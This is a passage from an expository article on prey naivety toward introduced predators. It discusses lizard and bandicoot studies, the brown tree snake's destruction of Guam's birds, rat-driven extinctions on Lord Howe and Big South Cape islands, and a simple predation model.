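Carthey and Blumstein combine recognition with the levels of naivety to predict how prey will fare. They expect populations that do not recognise the predator to decline, probably to extinction. Prey that know the archetype should do well, though their main risk is over-reacting. The outlook is less certain for prey that recognise a predator only by general marks, because they know it is dangerous but not how it hunts, and may choose a defence meant for a different animal.

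The scheme helps sort cases, but some of its predictions are hard to prove wrong. Carthey and Blumstein concede that nobody can say in general how long a "medium" absence is, because it depends on the species and on whether the defence is learned. "Long enough" to adapt is just as vague, so if prey still ignore a predator after 200 years, one can always conclude that 200 years was not long enough. The predictions about archetypes are easier to test, because a researcher can say in advance which predators are alike.

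### Lizards and the scent of invaders that had not arrived

Gérard and colleagues tested lizards in New Caledonia, in the south-west Pacific, using the scents of two animals that had not yet established themselves there, to avoid testing prey that had already had time to change. These were the small Indian mongoose, which eats lizards, and the cane toad, which the researchers treated mainly as a competitor for food and shelter. For comparison, they used two animals introduced in the nineteenth century, the cat and the golden bell frog, to find out whether living with cats had prepared lizards for mongooses and whether living with the frogs had prepared them for toads.

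Gérard and colleagues caught 330 skinks, which are active by day, and 79 geckos, which are active at night. They put each lizard in a box at the time it would normally look for somewhere to hide. The box held two ceramic tiles, one covering a paper towel with the scent of one of the four animals and the other covering a towel with distilled water. After two hours the researchers checked which tile the lizard was under. Each skink was tested with one scent, and each gecko with all of them in turn. The scent of a seabird that the lizards would never have encountered served as a control to test whether they avoided any strange smell, and they did not.

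The geckos avoided none of the scents, not even that of cats, which had been eating them for more than a century. The skinks avoided the scents of cats and cane toads but not those of bell frogs or, by the usual statistical standard, mongooses. The skinks at first seem to have learned or evolved to recognise the cat but not the mongoose, another hunting mammal.

The evidence for that distinction is thin. The published estimates imply that, among skinks that chose a tile, about 74% avoided the cat scent and about 66% avoided the mongoose scent. Only about 40 skinks in each group chose a tile, so chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Cats and mongooses also belong to different families, so by the usual rule of thumb they are not the same archetype, although Gérard and colleagues grouped them as mammalian predators. The toad result also fits the archetype idea poorly, since the skinks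 avoided the unknown toad but not the familiar frog that should have prepared them for it. The toad towels also carried poison that the researchers had squeezed from the toads' glands, and the skinks may simply have disliked it.

An earlier experiment, which Frank and colleagues cite, found that the same species of skink responded to the scent of Pacific rats, which had been there for thousands of years, but not to the scents of ship rats or cats. The lack of response to cats contradicts the later result. The different responses to the two rats are also hard to explain with archetypes, because the rats are close relatives and long experience of one should have helped the skinks recognise the other.

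### Bandicoots and dogs

Bandicoots dig for food in suburban gardens at night and leave cone-shaped holes in the lawn. Researchers used gardens in Sydney and in Hobart, Tasmania, to compare bandicoots with different histories. Dingoes, close relatives of domestic dogs, reached mainland Australia about 4,000 years ago but never reached Tasmania. European settlers brought dogs and cats to both places about 200 years ago. If bandicoots learn to recognise dogs through long experience of dingoes, those in Sydney should avoid gardens with dogs and those in Hobart should not.

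For *When Does an Alien Become a Native Species?*, Carthey and Banks (2012) delivered 2,000 questionnaires to homes beside national parks in Sydney and analysed replies about 197 gardens. Gardens with dogs were less likely to have bandicoot holes than gardens without pets, and dog owners were more than twice as likely to say they rarely or never saw fresh holes. Cats made no difference. Nearly three-quarters of the dogs went out at night once a week or less, so the dogs were probably not just chasing the bandicoots away.

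Frank and colleagues tested the idea in Hobart, where 548 residents answered a similar survey. Neither dogs nor cats made any detectable difference to whether people saw bandicoots or their droppings. The odds of a sighting in gardens with dogs were 1.05 times those in gardens without, with an uncertainty range of 0.68 to 1.62. More than 25 residents reported that their pets had killed bandicoots, so the danger was real. Tasmanian bandicoots had evolved alongside Tasmanian devils, quolls and owls. If they are naive about dogs, experience of predators in general did not prepare them for dogs, which would favour the idea of archetypes.

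But the two surveys differed in what they measured. In Sydney, the effect appeared in reports of holes. Frank and colleagues did not ask about holes, because people in Hobart might have confused them with those of other animals, such as echidnas. The only measure common to both surveys was sightings of bandicoots, which were unrelated to whether the household had a dog in either city. The contrast between the cities may therefore come from the questions asked rather than from differences in the bandicoots' behaviour. Most of the Sydney reports also probably concerned a different species, the long-nosed bandicoot, which does not live in Hobart.

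Frank and colleagues also consider whether Hobart's bandicoots recognise dogs but visit the gardens anyway because they are hungry or the food there is good. They doubt it because they see no reason why this would be true in Hobart and not in Sydney. This reasoning holds only if bandicoots behave differently in the two cities, which the sightings do not show. The dingo explanation has some support from other research. *Australian native mammals recognize and respond to alien predators*, a meta-analysis of 94 responses, found that Australian mammals consistently recognise introduced foxes, possibly because of their long experience with dingoes.

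## Guam and the brown tree snake

Experiments with scents and stuffed foxes can show whether animals recognise a predator, but not whether a species will die out if its members don't. The bird losses on Guam give some idea of the extinction risk. The island, the largest in Micronesia at about 540 square kilometres, lost nearly all its native forest birds in the second half of the twentieth century, mostly to one introduced predator, the brown tree snake.

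Guam's birds had no experience of an animal like the brown tree snake. The island's only other snake is a small burrower that people often mistake for an earthworm (McCoid 1991, *Brown tree snake (Boiga irregularis) on Guam*). *The Role of Introduced Species in the Degradation of Island Ecosystems* (Fritts and Rodda 1998) reconstructs the food web of northern Guam's forests in 1945. Kingfishers ate small lizards, very large geckos ate smaller ones, and monitor lizards took the occasional egg or small animal. No predator specialised in hunting vertebrates in the trees at night. Prehistoric people had probably brought rats, which climb and rob nests, so the bird species present in 1945 had already survived one kind of nest robber, but that experience did not save them from the snake.

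### Arrival and spread

The brown tree snake is slender, mildly venomous and active at night. It is native to eastern Indonesia, New Guinea, the Solomon Islands and parts of Australia. By day it shelters in dark places, which can include vehicles and shipping containers, according to the National Research Council's *The Scientific Bases for Preservation of the Mariana Crow* (1997).

During the Second World War the United States had a huge naval base on Manus, in the Admiralty Islands north of New Guinea. After the war the base became a staging point for vehicles, aircraft and supplies that had been standing in the jungle. Ships took some of this to Guam, about 1,500 km to the north, and brown tree snakes probably travelled inside it in the late 1940s. Rodda, Fritts and Conry (1992), in *Origin and Population Growth of the Brown Tree Snake*, traced the route using transport records and the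 snakes' scale counts, which vary between islands. Richmond, Wood and colleagues (2014), in *Testing for multiple invasion routes and source populations*, confirmed it with DNA, finding that all of Guam's snakes came from the Admiralty Islands and that fewer than ten animals could have founded the population.

The snakes are badly inbred, as expected from so few founders. In *Genomic structural variation rescues a classic biological invader from a population bottleneck*, Osborne, Foote and colleagues (2026) found that the two copies of the DNA are identical in long stretches covering roughly half of the genome, a level comparable to that of threatened species. They also found nearly 19,000 places where larger pieces of DNA differ between copies, and they suggest that this variation protected the population from the effects of inbreeding.

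Residents near the naval port reported snakes four to eight feet long in the early and mid-1950s. In the early 1980s the biologist Julie Savidge asked people all over Guam when they had first noticed the snake. Those at the northern end of the island, 35 km from the harbour, had not noticed it until the 1980s. However, a visiting reptile specialist had caught one there in 1968, so the residents were probably remembering when snakes became common. The snake had reached every part of Guam by about 1970, but its numbers took another decade or more to peak in each area. This delay made it harder to connect the snake's arrival with the loss of the birds.

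Rodda, Fritts and Conry estimated that one northern site had about 100 snakes per hectare (a square 100 metres on a side) at the population's peak in 1985. Fritts and Rodda point out that even half that density is about ten times what biologists have recorded for other fairly large snakes away from water and dens.

### Decades without an explanation

Birds began to disappear from southern Guam in the 1950s and 1960s. Residents noticed that the noisy birds were gone, along with the fruit bats that people ate. In the 1970s government biologists stopped surveying the south because it had no native birds or bats left to count. *Guam: A Problem in Avian Conservation* (Marshall 1985) reports that by 1979 the forest birds occupied only 5–10% of their former range and had retreated to the northern tip of the island. They were missing from plenty of suitable forest elsewhere. The island's wildlife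 division had asked the US government in 1978 to list seven of the birds as endangered, but the listing did not take effect until August 1984. By then one of them, the local form of the bridled white-eye, was too rare for captive breeding, and it soon died out.

The birds' decline had several plausible causes. American forces had bombarded Guam for weeks before recapturing it from Japan, and more than 200,000 soldiers had then joined a civilian population of about 22,000. They built airfields and warehouses, mostly on undeveloped land. For several decades after the war, people also spread DDT and similar pesticides heavily over the island. Disease was another possibility, because biologists suspected that blood parasites had destroyed Hawaii's native birds. Guam had also acquired a new shrew and the black drongo, a bird that chases smaller birds from its territory.

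Fritts and Rodda reject most of these explanations because the timing doesn't fit. No species disappeared from the forests when clearing and pesticide use were at their worst. Many clearings grew back after the 1950s, yet nearly every native species then declined. Typhoons also strike Guam more often than old forest can regrow, so few if any of the native animals depended on undisturbed forest. The only attempt to measure the drongo's effect on smaller birds found none.

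### How Savidge identified the snake

In her doctoral research, *The Role of Disease and Predation in The Decline of Guam's Avifauna*, Savidge (1986) investigated whether disease or predation had caused the decline of Guam's birds. She tested domestic, native and introduced birds for bacteria, viruses and parasites. She found no viruses, did not consistently find harmful bacteria, and saw no sign of an epidemic in 105 carcasses. In *Was disease involved in the decimation of Guam's avifauna?*, Savidge, Sileo and Siegfried (1992) found that blood slides from 260 birds contained none of the parasites that biologists suspected of causing bird declines in Hawaii.

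A disease that kills quickly might leave few sick birds to sample, so Savidge also used sentinels, healthy animals placed in an area to see whether they fall ill. She put disease-free birds from the American mainland, and white-eyes from the nearby island of Saipan, in the habitat of Guam's last native birds. She left 106 exposed to insects and other disease carriers and protected 80. About a third received a drug that weakens the immune system. Exposed birds did not die significantly more often than protected ones. Many of the drugged birds died, but of various causes. The experiment could not rule out a disease that had swept through the south in the 1960s and then vanished. But the northern birds were still declining while Savidge worked, so whatever was killing them should still have been present.

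The evidence for the snake was much stronger. As its range expanded northwards, the forest birds' range shrank to match. It was also the only known predator of birds on Guam that did not live on the neighbouring islands, where bird numbers had stayed fairly stable.

Savidge (1987), in *Extinction of an Island Forest Avifauna by an Introduced Snake*, also measured how often snakes found birds. She baited traps with live quail and hung them one to three metres above the forest floor. A teaching guide, Teaching Issues and Experiments in Ecology's *Brown Tree Snakes and Bird Extinctions on the Island of Guam*, says each trap had a hinged door that let a predator in but not out. The Ecological Society of America, which publishes the guide, reports that 15 to 30 traps were left at each of seven sites for up to 14 days. Wild birds were rare or gone at three sites, declining at two and stable at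 two. Snakes took exceptionally large numbers of quail where wild birds had declined, and few or none where wild birds were stable. Because caged quail cannot flee, the experiment measured how likely snakes were to find a bird, but not how well a wild bird could have escaped.

Small mammals had declined too. Savidge repeated trapping that others had done before the snake arrived and found 94% fewer small mammals in fields. They were still abundant in savanna, where snakes were scarce. A bird disease could not have caused this pattern.

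When Savidge presented her maps at an ornithologists' meeting in New York in 1983, part of the audience was hostile. Marshall recalls that few people could believe "that a mere snake was that efficient a predator". Biologists had never before blamed a snake for an extinction.

Savidge's case was still circumstantial, because nobody could remove the snakes from Guam and see whether the birds recovered. Rodda, Fritts and colleagues, in a paper on eradicating island snakes, describe two fenced one-hectare plots from which a colleague later removed every snake. Within a year the number of lizards had roughly doubled. The plots had no birds or bats left that could have responded.

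The survival of the island swiftlet also supports Savidge's conclusion. Swiftlets roost and nest in caves, and by the late 1990s they had abandoned every cave on Guam but one. Snakes hunt at that cave's entrance and along its walls, but its ceiling seems too smooth for them to climb.

The snake did not cause every loss. Fritts and Rodda compared each decline with what happened on nearby islands, and they blame the musk shrew for the decline of the pelagic gecko. This gecko lives on the ground, and it disappeared from much of Guam while the snakes still hunted in the trees. It also vanished from Saipan and Tinian, which had shrews but no brown tree snakes, and survived on Rota, which had neither.

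### How many birds Guam lost

Wiles and colleagues (2003) give the most complete count in *Impacts of the Brown Tree Snake*, using surveys of northern Guam from 1976 to 1998 and unpublished records. They concluded that the snake had severely affected 22 of the island's 25 resident bird species and that 12 had been extirpated, meaning lost from one place but possibly surviving elsewhere. In the north, species that declined by 90% took 8.9 years on average. At Pajon Basin, a forest site, the same decline took 1.6 years. If the birds declined at a constant rate, they lost about 23% of their remaining numbers each year across the north and about 76% at Pajon Basin.

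Other sources give totals from 8 to 13, mainly because they count different groups of birds:

| Source | What it counts | Birds lost |
|---|---|---|
| McCoid | Native forest birds lost mainly to the snake | 8 |
| Fritts and Rodda | Native forest birds lost to the snake, including one doubtful case | 9 |
| Fritts and Rodda | Native forest birds lost for any reason | 10 of 13 |
| National Research Council | All native birds probably lost to the snake | 12 of 22 |
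| Wiles and colleagues | All resident birds, native and introduced | 12 of 25 |

The doubtful case is the nightingale reed-warbler, which disappeared in the 1960s. The snake may have eaten the last of these birds, but people were also draining and developing the marshes where the birds lived. The tenth forest bird is the Micronesian megapode, which people hunted and which was probably gone before the snake came. The National Research Council adds three seabirds that used to breed on Guam and now only visit. Elsewhere in the same chapter, it gives a total of 13 rather than 12, without explaining the difference. Its 12 species may not be the same as those of Wiles and colleagues, who include introduced birds.

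Not every bird species that disappeared from Guam went extinct. The Guam flycatcher, which lived nowhere else, did, but the Guam rail and Guam kingfisher survived in captivity, and some other species still live on neighbouring islands. McCoid estimates that at least 300,000 insect-eating and omnivorous birds are missing from Guam. The island also lost several lizard species and two of its three bat species, the bats for reasons that remain unclear. By 1990, only three native vertebrate species, all small lizards, remained in most of the forest.

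The smallest and most abundant birds disappeared first. The Guam rail and the Mariana fruit bat, which are larger and longer-lived, lasted about ten years longer in any given area. If snakes can take the young but not the adults, a long-lived species can seem secure for years while no young survive to replace the adults. In the late 1990s just over 100 fruit bats remained, and for more than a decade almost no young had survived.

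### Four explanations

Snakes have reached other new places and done far less damage. Fritts and Rodda consider four explanations for what happened on Guam: the prey's naivety, the supply of other food, the snake's abilities and the island's ecology.

They support the first mainly by comparing native with introduced species. Almost all the native forest species disappeared or nearly did, but Fritts and Rodda knew of no introduced species that had. The introduced animals mostly came from places with snakes, so they should have had better defences.

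This comparison is weaker than it looks. Wiles and colleagues later recorded the loss of an introduced bird, the chestnut munia. McCoid had already reported that the oceanic gecko was gone from Guam. He counted it as native, but Fritts and Rodda themselves think prehistoric people brought it there. The National Research Council also judges that the snake probably reduced the populations of at least half of the eight introduced bird species.

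The introduced birds also tended to live where snakes were scarce. The Eurasian tree sparrow kept to towns and roadsides, and the francolin and the quail to grassland. Savidge found that prey were safe only in urban areas, in savanna, and on concrete or metal structures. Native birds benefited from these refuges too, and by 1998 the largest remaining group of Micronesian starlings, about 50 birds, lived in a town. Wiles and colleagues found that the best predictor of a bird's survival was its ability to nest and roost where there were few snakes. Introduced birds may therefore have survived because of where they lived rather than because they recognised snakes.

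The green anole shows that a history with snakes may not be enough to protect a species. The lizard is native to the south-eastern United States, where snakes are common, and a resident released it on Guam in about 1955 to control insects. It spread over much of the island and then became rare outside the towns. In 1985 researchers examined 168 snakes from one northern site and found 91 lizards inside them, 52% of which were anoles. Anoles made up only 4.3% of the 494 lizards the researchers caught there. No one has found an anole at that site since. The anole sleeps at the tips of branches, where the brown tree snake searches at night.

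Until 1998 only one experiment had directly compared the defences of Guam's animals. Earl Campbell simulated a predator approaching two species of gecko at night, the native mourning gecko and the house gecko, which prehistoric people probably introduced. The native geckos fled 37% of the time and the introduced ones 76%, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Fritts and Rodda treat this as an example of island tameness.

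However, the experiment compared only one species on each side, so the gap could reflect any difference between the two geckos. It also tested how they reacted to a disturbance, not whether they could recognise a snake. And the tamer gecko, the only native species whose tameness has been measured, survived the snake. It is one of the three small lizards still found all over Guam, perhaps because it is so small that it interests only the youngest snakes.

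Rodda, Fritts and colleagues recount that a brown tree snake got into Savidge's aviary one night among some bridled white-eyes, small birds that roost pressed together in a row. It ate them one after another, and the remaining birds stayed on the branch beside it. This looks like level one naivety, a failure to recognise the danger, though even a bird that knew about snakes might have stayed where it was, because most perching birds cannot fly safely in the dark and these were in a cage.

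Naivety may not be the whole explanation. Birds in the snake's native range may have better defences, but the National Research Council notes that nobody had specifically studied this. It suggests that those birds may be safer mainly because they meet fewer snakes. On Malaita, in the Solomon Islands, searchers saw brown tree snakes at only 5% of the rate that the same searchers did on Guam.

The food supply probably explains the difference in snake numbers. Young brown tree snakes need very small prey, and in their native range many seem to starve before they grow up. On Guam, small lizards were abundant, and many of them were introduced. One introduced lizard, the curious skink, became the main food of most of the island's snakes, while the largest snakes also ate introduced rats. Fritts and Rodda argue that without introduced prey, the snakes of northern Guam would have had almost nothing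 to eat in 1985, when their numbers peaked.

The snake was also an unusually capable predator. It eats almost any vertebrate, can swallow prey weighing up to 70% of its own weight, and climbs well enough to reach nearly every nest. It can change its habits too. Before 1985, more than 95% of the power cuts that snakes caused on Guam happened at night, but afterwards a growing share happened in the morning. After the birds disappeared, the snakes also began to hunt on the ground, where the skinks were.

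Brown tree snakes kill even birds that are too large for them to swallow. Virginia Tech (2024) reports that a team led by Martin Kastner tracked 461 fledglings on Guam between 2019 and 2022. Of the 294 that died, snakes killed 58% and cats 30%. About half of the birds that snakes killed were covered in saliva but uneaten. A snake can therefore kill more birds than it needs for food.

But the brown tree snake breeds slowly, with a typical clutch of about five eggs on Guam, which should limit the damage it does. At least 20 related species also share its dangerous habits. Fritts and Rodda doubt that the snake's abilities are enough to explain the losses.

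Guam's ecology also helped the snake. The island is warm all year and, like many oceanic islands, has very dense populations of lizards. Across 15 simple island communities, Fritts and Rodda found an average of 16.3 kg of lizards per hectare, about 26 times the 0.63 kg they found at 23 tropical mainland sites. According to the teaching guide, Savidge also blamed Guam's low forest canopy, which made the birds easy to reach, and the absence of predators and competitors. Other tropical islands also have a mild climate and plenty of lizards, which suggests that the same thing could happen there.

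Fritts and Rodda conclude that prey naivety was probably a major cause of Guam's wildlife losses, and that introduced prey made this naivety far more destructive by keeping the snakes numerous.

### Why naivety and other prey multiply

A predator that depends on one kind of prey seldom eats the last of it. As the prey become scarce, the predators starve or fail to breed, which gives the surviving prey a chance to recover. Guam's birds did not recover this way because snakes that could no longer find birds could eat skinks. Savidge described this mechanism in 1987. Ecologists call it hyperpredation, in which more resilient prey keep up a predator's numbers while it preys heavily on a rare species.

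A simple equation shows why this is so dangerous for naive prey:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − aPN

Here N is the number of prey and K is the number the habitat can hold. The first term describes growth, which occurs at a rate *r* when the population is small and slows to zero as N approaches K. The second term describes predation. P is the density of predators and *a* is the kill rate per predator, so predators kill a fraction of roughly *a* × P of the prey each year. P does not depend on N, because other prey sustain the predators.

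If the prey survive, their numbers settle where growth and predation balance, which is at

N = K(1 − aP/r)

If *aP* is greater than *r*, there is no such balance, and the prey decline until none are left.

Suppose, for illustration, that *r* is 0.4 a year and there are 20 snakes per hectare. Wary prey, with *a* = 0.01, lose about 20% of their number to snakes each year and settle at half of K. Naive prey are four times as easy to catch, with *a* = 0.04. The snakes kill them at a rate of 0.8 a year, twice their maximum growth rate, so they die out. Starting from K, they fall to a tenth of it in about 4.3 years. This is between the 1.6 and 8.9 years that Wiles and colleagues measured, but the inputs are invented, so the match does not test the model.

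The outcome also depends on how many snakes there are. With the same illustrative values, but only five snakes per hectare in one case, the prey end up as follows:

| | 5 snakes per hectare | 20 snakes per hectare |
|---|---|---|
| Wary prey (*a* = 0.01) | 88% of K | 50% of K |
| Naive prey (*a* = 0.04) | 50% of K | Die out |

Half of the prey survive if they are naive or if the snakes have a large supply of other food, but none survive if both are true, because the equation multiplies *a* by P. It therefore makes little sense to divide Guam's losses into a percentage due to naivety and a percentage due to introduced skinks. Removing either one might have saved some of the birds.

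Wariness protects prey only up to a point. In this example, even wary prey die out once there are more than 40 snakes per hectare, and northern Guam had about 100 per hectare in 1985. This may be why introduced birds whose ancestors had lived with snakes also declined.

The model assumes that each bird's risk stays the same however rare the birds become. But if some can nest out of reach, as the swiftlets do in their cave, the risk to the remaining population falls and a small group can persist. The model also uses *a* to measure naivety, although prey can be easy to catch for other reasons. The anole, for example, had a high *a* because of where it slept. For many of Guam's birds, nobody knows how much of their vulnerability came from failing to recognise the snake and how much from small bodies, exposed nests or an inability to fly in the dark.

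P also changed. After the birds were gone from the north, snake numbers there fell to between 35 and 50 per hectare, which the National Research Council says was still about ten times the density in the native range. Halving the number of snakes in the example would not save the naive prey. At ten snakes per hectare, predation exactly cancels the prey's fastest possible growth, so they would continue to decline, but more slowly.

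Fritts and Rodda saw no reason why introduced prey could not support Guam's snakes indefinitely. Forests surveyed in 1995 had nearly 400 lizards for every snake. The snakes may therefore never run out of food, so the return of the native birds depends on people keeping snake numbers down.

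## Rats, cats and human hunters on other islands

The brown tree snake devastated one island, but rats have reached island groups almost everywhere outside the polar regions. Rats therefore provide a much broader record of what happens when birds meet an unfamiliar predator.

Three species of rat have spread with people. The Pacific rat, which usually weighs 60–80 g, travelled with the ancestors of the Polynesians and had reached New Zealand, Hawaii and Easter Island by about 700 years ago. The ship rat, or black rat, is about twice as heavy and spread on European ships. The Norway rat, heavier still, followed from the eighteenth century. They differ in which birds they can reach. In *Direct Impacts of Seabird Predators on Island Biota other than Seabirds*, Drake, Bodey and colleagues describe the Norway rat as the best swimmer and the ship rat as such a good climber that biologists often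 think of it as a tree-dweller.

### How rats and cats kill birds

Ship rats eat eggs up to 60 mm long, about the length of a hen's egg, and nestlings, according to the British Ornithologists' Union. They sometimes kill small adult birds on the nest. A sitting bird stays there for weeks, so a rat that finds it at night may kill the parent as well as the brood.

A population declines much faster if it loses parents as well as eggs. Suppose that 90% of adults survive each year, as in many long-lived birds. If rats eat every egg and chick, the population takes about six and a half years to halve. If rats also kill 30% of the adults each year, it halves in about a year and a half. Small songbirds have shorter lives. If only half of the adults survive each year, a population of 1,000 that raises no young falls to about one bird in ten years, even if rats never catch an adult.

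Rats eat mostly plants, but they can cause such losses even when each rat eats very few birds. In dry scrub in the Galápagos, only 15% of ship rats had eaten birds, and birds made up 6% of those rats' food. Drake and colleagues cite a calculation that even this could remove 34 birds per hectare every month. This is another form of hyperpredation, because seeds and fruit sustain the rats as skinks sustained Guam's snakes.

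Cats and foxes can kill birds at every stage of life. Birds that nest on the ground are the most exposed, since pigs, dogs and all three rat species can reach them too. Flightless birds are also less able to escape once a predator finds them, and many lay small clutches and breed slowly. Nesting in a tree gives some protection, but not much against ship rats. In Polynesia, rats robbed flycatcher nests on horizontal branches more often than another species' nests on steeper branches.

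Different predators may also wipe out a species in stages. The Stephens Island wren, a tiny New Zealand bird, lived across the main islands until Pacific rats arrived. It then survived only on one small island, where cats killed the last of the population in 1894.

### Lord Howe Island after 1918

Lord Howe Island covers about 15 square kilometres and lies 600 km east of Australia. Nobody is known to have lived there before British ships found it in 1788, and its only native land mammals were two species of small bat. House mice arrived around the 1860s. In June 1918 the steamship *Makambo* ran aground, and ship rats escaped onto the island. The rats reached plague numbers within two years, according to an official report, *Lord Howe Island Rodent Eradication Project* (Nixon and Harper, 2025).

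Five kinds of forest bird then died out, two of them full species and three of them local subspecies. Lord Howe Island Museum's *Extinct Birds* describes where they lived and when they disappeared:

| Bird | Nest or habitat | Disappearance |
|---|---|---|
| Lord Howe starling | Nested in hollows in dead trees and tree ferns | Gone by 1919 |
| Robust silvereye | Built loose, cup-shaped nests, sometimes in shrubs | Extinct by 1923 |
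| Lord Howe thrush | Nested on the ground | Gone within six years of the shipwreck |
| Lord Howe fantail | Nested on horizontal branches | Almost gone by 1924, with no later records |
| Lord Howe warbler | Lived in the forest canopy | Last recorded in 1928 |

The museum also states that 40% of the island's endemic birds were extinct within two years, which is hard to reconcile with these dates. The imaginary songbirds above would last about a decade if they raised no young. The starling disappeared much faster, so rats may have been killing adults in their nest holes, or a few birds may have survived unnoticed.

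Rats may not have been the only cause of these losses. The thrush had been declining since 1913, which the museum attributes to people, cats, dogs, goats and pigs, and disease may have contributed to the warbler's extinction. But all five birds had survived more than 80 years of settlement and about 50 years of mice, then disappeared within ten years of the rats' arrival. Nixon and Harper add that researchers have linked rats to the loss of 13 invertebrate species and two plants.

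Other birds survived the same rats. The robust silvereye died out, but a smaller silvereye, from a species that also lives elsewhere, still has about 5,000 breeding birds on the island. The Lord Howe woodhen, a flightless rail, also survived. Adults are much heavier than ship rats, which may have helped them. After rats and mice were removed from the island in 2019, the woodhen population more than tripled to over 1,200, and the breeding success of black-winged petrels rose from 2.5% to over 50%, according to the Lord Howe Island Board. Long-lived seabirds like these petrels can persist through many bad breeding seasons.

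### Big South Cape Island in the 1960s

Big South Cape Island lies off Stewart Island, in the far south of New Zealand, and covers about 10 square kilometres. Māori families visited each autumn to harvest young seabirds, called muttonbirds, but left its low forest largely unchanged. It was one of the last refuges for several land bird species that had disappeared from the mainland.

*The legacy of Big South Cape* (Bell, Bell and Merton, 2016) recounts what happened when ship rats reached Big South Cape Island. Brian Bell and Don Merton found no rats when they surveyed the island in 1961. In May 1963, a muttonbirder noticed gnawed potatoes in a hut at the northern end. When the muttonbirding families returned early in 1964, rats had eaten their stores and stripped the wallpaper as high as they could reach to get at the paste. By April, most birds were gone from the northern half of the island.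 By August and September, most of the forest was silent. Robins and fernbirds had disappeared, and saddlebacks, a kind of wattlebird, survived only in the south.

New Zealand's Wildlife Service tried to move the rarest birds to smaller islands that had no rats:

- The team caught 36 saddlebacks and released them on two islands, which saved the South Island saddleback from extinction.
- They caught nine bush wrens, of which three died in captivity. They released the other six on an island of eight hectares, where someone last saw the species in 1972.
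- They caught three snipe, but one escaped and the other two, both males, died before they could be moved.

The wren and the Stewart Island snipe became extinct. So did the greater short-tailed bat, which nobody tried to move because biologists did not yet know it was a separate species.

This is stronger evidence against rats than most island extinctions provide, because nobody had cleared the forest and biologists had visited shortly before the rats spread. The case is less clear for the snipe, because people had introduced the weka, a large predatory rail, in the 1920s, and by the 1960s the snipe were already scarce and confined to the top of the island.

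The chairman of the Nature Conservation Council wanted to monitor the island rather than intervene, because he expected the birds and rats to reach a balance. Bell and colleagues write that many eminent ecologists at a symposium in 1976 still rejected the idea that rats had caused the extinctions. Rat numbers did eventually crash because the rats had exhausted their food, according to the British Ornithologists' Union, but by then it was too late to save the wren and the snipe.

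### The global record

Islands make up about 5.3% of the world's land but account for 75% of known extinctions of birds, mammals, amphibians and reptiles since 1500, according to *Globally important islands where eradicating invasive mammals will benefit highly threatened vertebrates*. The ecologist Tim Doherty and colleagues (2016) linked introduced predatory mammals to the loss of 87 bird, 45 mammal and 10 reptile species, or 58% of the world's recent extinctions in those groups. They describe their results in The Conversation's *Invasive predators are eating the world's animals to extinction*. Cats contributed to 63 extinctions and rodents to 75, though some species are counted in both totals. The predators threatened another 596 species, 81% of which lived only on islands.

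These figures count species for which researchers considered predators a cause, though not necessarily the only one, and whether or not anyone had measured the predators' effect. Wallach and Lundgren (2025) argue in *Review of evidence that foxes and cats cause extinctions of Australia's endemic mammals* that such counts rest largely on expert opinion. They report that Doherty and colleagues had no evidence for 46 of the 54 species they attributed to cats in this part of the data. Wallach is also among the critics who doubt that prey naivety lasts.

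Wallach and Lundgren then examined the evidence for Australian mammals. Of the lost populations blamed on foxes, 35% were last recorded before the earliest estimate of when foxes arrived. For cats, the figure was only 1%, though the order of events was uncertain for another 18%. For about four-fifths of the species said to be threatened by cats, they found no supporting study with data on both predator and prey numbers. Across the studies with such data, threatened mammals were scarcer where foxes were common, but there was no such relationship for cats.

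This is a serious challenge to the precision of the global totals, but a weaker one to the claim that introduced predators cause extinctions. The last record of an animal is only the last time somebody reported it, so a population may have survived until foxes arrived. Many of the missing studies could not have been done, because the animals were gone before anyone counted them. The review also covers Australian mammals, not the birds of remote islands, where extinctions such as those on Big South Cape are much better dated.

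*Avian extinction and mammalian introductions on oceanic islands* (Blackburn, Cassey and colleagues, 2004) compared bird losses across 220 islands, which avoids having to decide what killed each species. Birds were more likely to have disappeared from islands where more species of predatory mammal had become established after European colonisation. The effect was stronger for endemic birds, which fits the idea that birds with a long isolated history are naive. However, islands that received more predators may also have had more hunting and forest clearance. Unlike endemic birds, non-endemic birds can also return from elsewhere after a local loss.

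### How many exposed species survived

Lists of extinctions leave out the species that met introduced predators and survived. *Past and estimated future impact of invasive alien mammals on insular threatened vertebrate populations* (McCreless, Huff and colleagues, 2016) provides the best available total for calculating the share lost. It covers 2,656 populations of 1,257 extinct or highly threatened species on 1,024 islands. About 25% of those populations had disappeared since 1500.

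Of the 1,998 surviving populations in the analysis, 79% (roughly 1,580) lived on islands with introduced rats, cats, pigs, or members of the weasel and mongoose families. Even if all 651 lost populations had met these predators, about 71% of the exposed populations would have survived so far. The true share for island animals in general could be higher, because the data exclude species that are not highly threatened, or lower, because they exclude everything that people and their animals wiped out before 1500.

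A population that has survived so far can still be at risk. The tuatara, a lizard-like New Zealand reptile, lived alongside Pacific rats on nine islands. An adult tuatara can weigh five times as much as a Pacific rat, yet on five of the islands fewer than 20 tuatara remained, and on three others few young were surviving. After people removed the rats from three islands, more young tuatara appeared. Drake and colleagues infer that the rats had been eating the eggs and young. A survey that recorded only whether tuatara were present would have counted all nine populations as survivors.

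McCreless and colleagues used a statistical model to identify what made populations vulnerable. On uninhabited islands, rats particularly increased the risk to amphibians, reptiles, flying birds and mammals that cannot fly, while cats greatly increased the risk to flightless birds. Rats did more harm on small islands, where there are fewer places to hide. The model was moderately accurate. Given a lost population and a surviving one, it would assign the lost one the higher risk about three times out of four.

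The model predicts that without further conservation work, 45% of the surviving populations will disappear, or 24% on its most cautious assumption about false alarms. It predicts the loss of 67% of flying bird populations but only 17% of flightless ones. Many of the most vulnerable flightless birds had probably disappeared before 1500, so the data include mainly those that were hardier or lived out of predators' reach. The lower figure therefore doesn't mean that being flightless protects birds from cats.

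Refuges saved many other species. The Aleutian cackling goose, which nests on islands off Alaska, survived only on three fox-free islands, with fewer than 1,000 birds left. After people removed foxes from other islands and moved geese there, the population grew to more than 35,000. In New Zealand, some large flightless insects called weta have coexisted with rats because they shelter in holes that rats cannot enter. Neither the geese nor the weta had to recognise the predator to survive.

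### Islands with native rats or land crabs

If naivety makes birds vulnerable to rats, birds that have long lived with similar predators should suffer less. In 1985 the New Zealand ecologist Ian Atkinson observed that introduced rats seemed to have caused fewer bird losses on islands with native rats or land crabs, which also eat eggs and chicks. According to a species profile from the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), there are few signs of rat-driven declines between about 15°N and 20°S, where land crabs live. Birds there may have kept defences that also work against rats.

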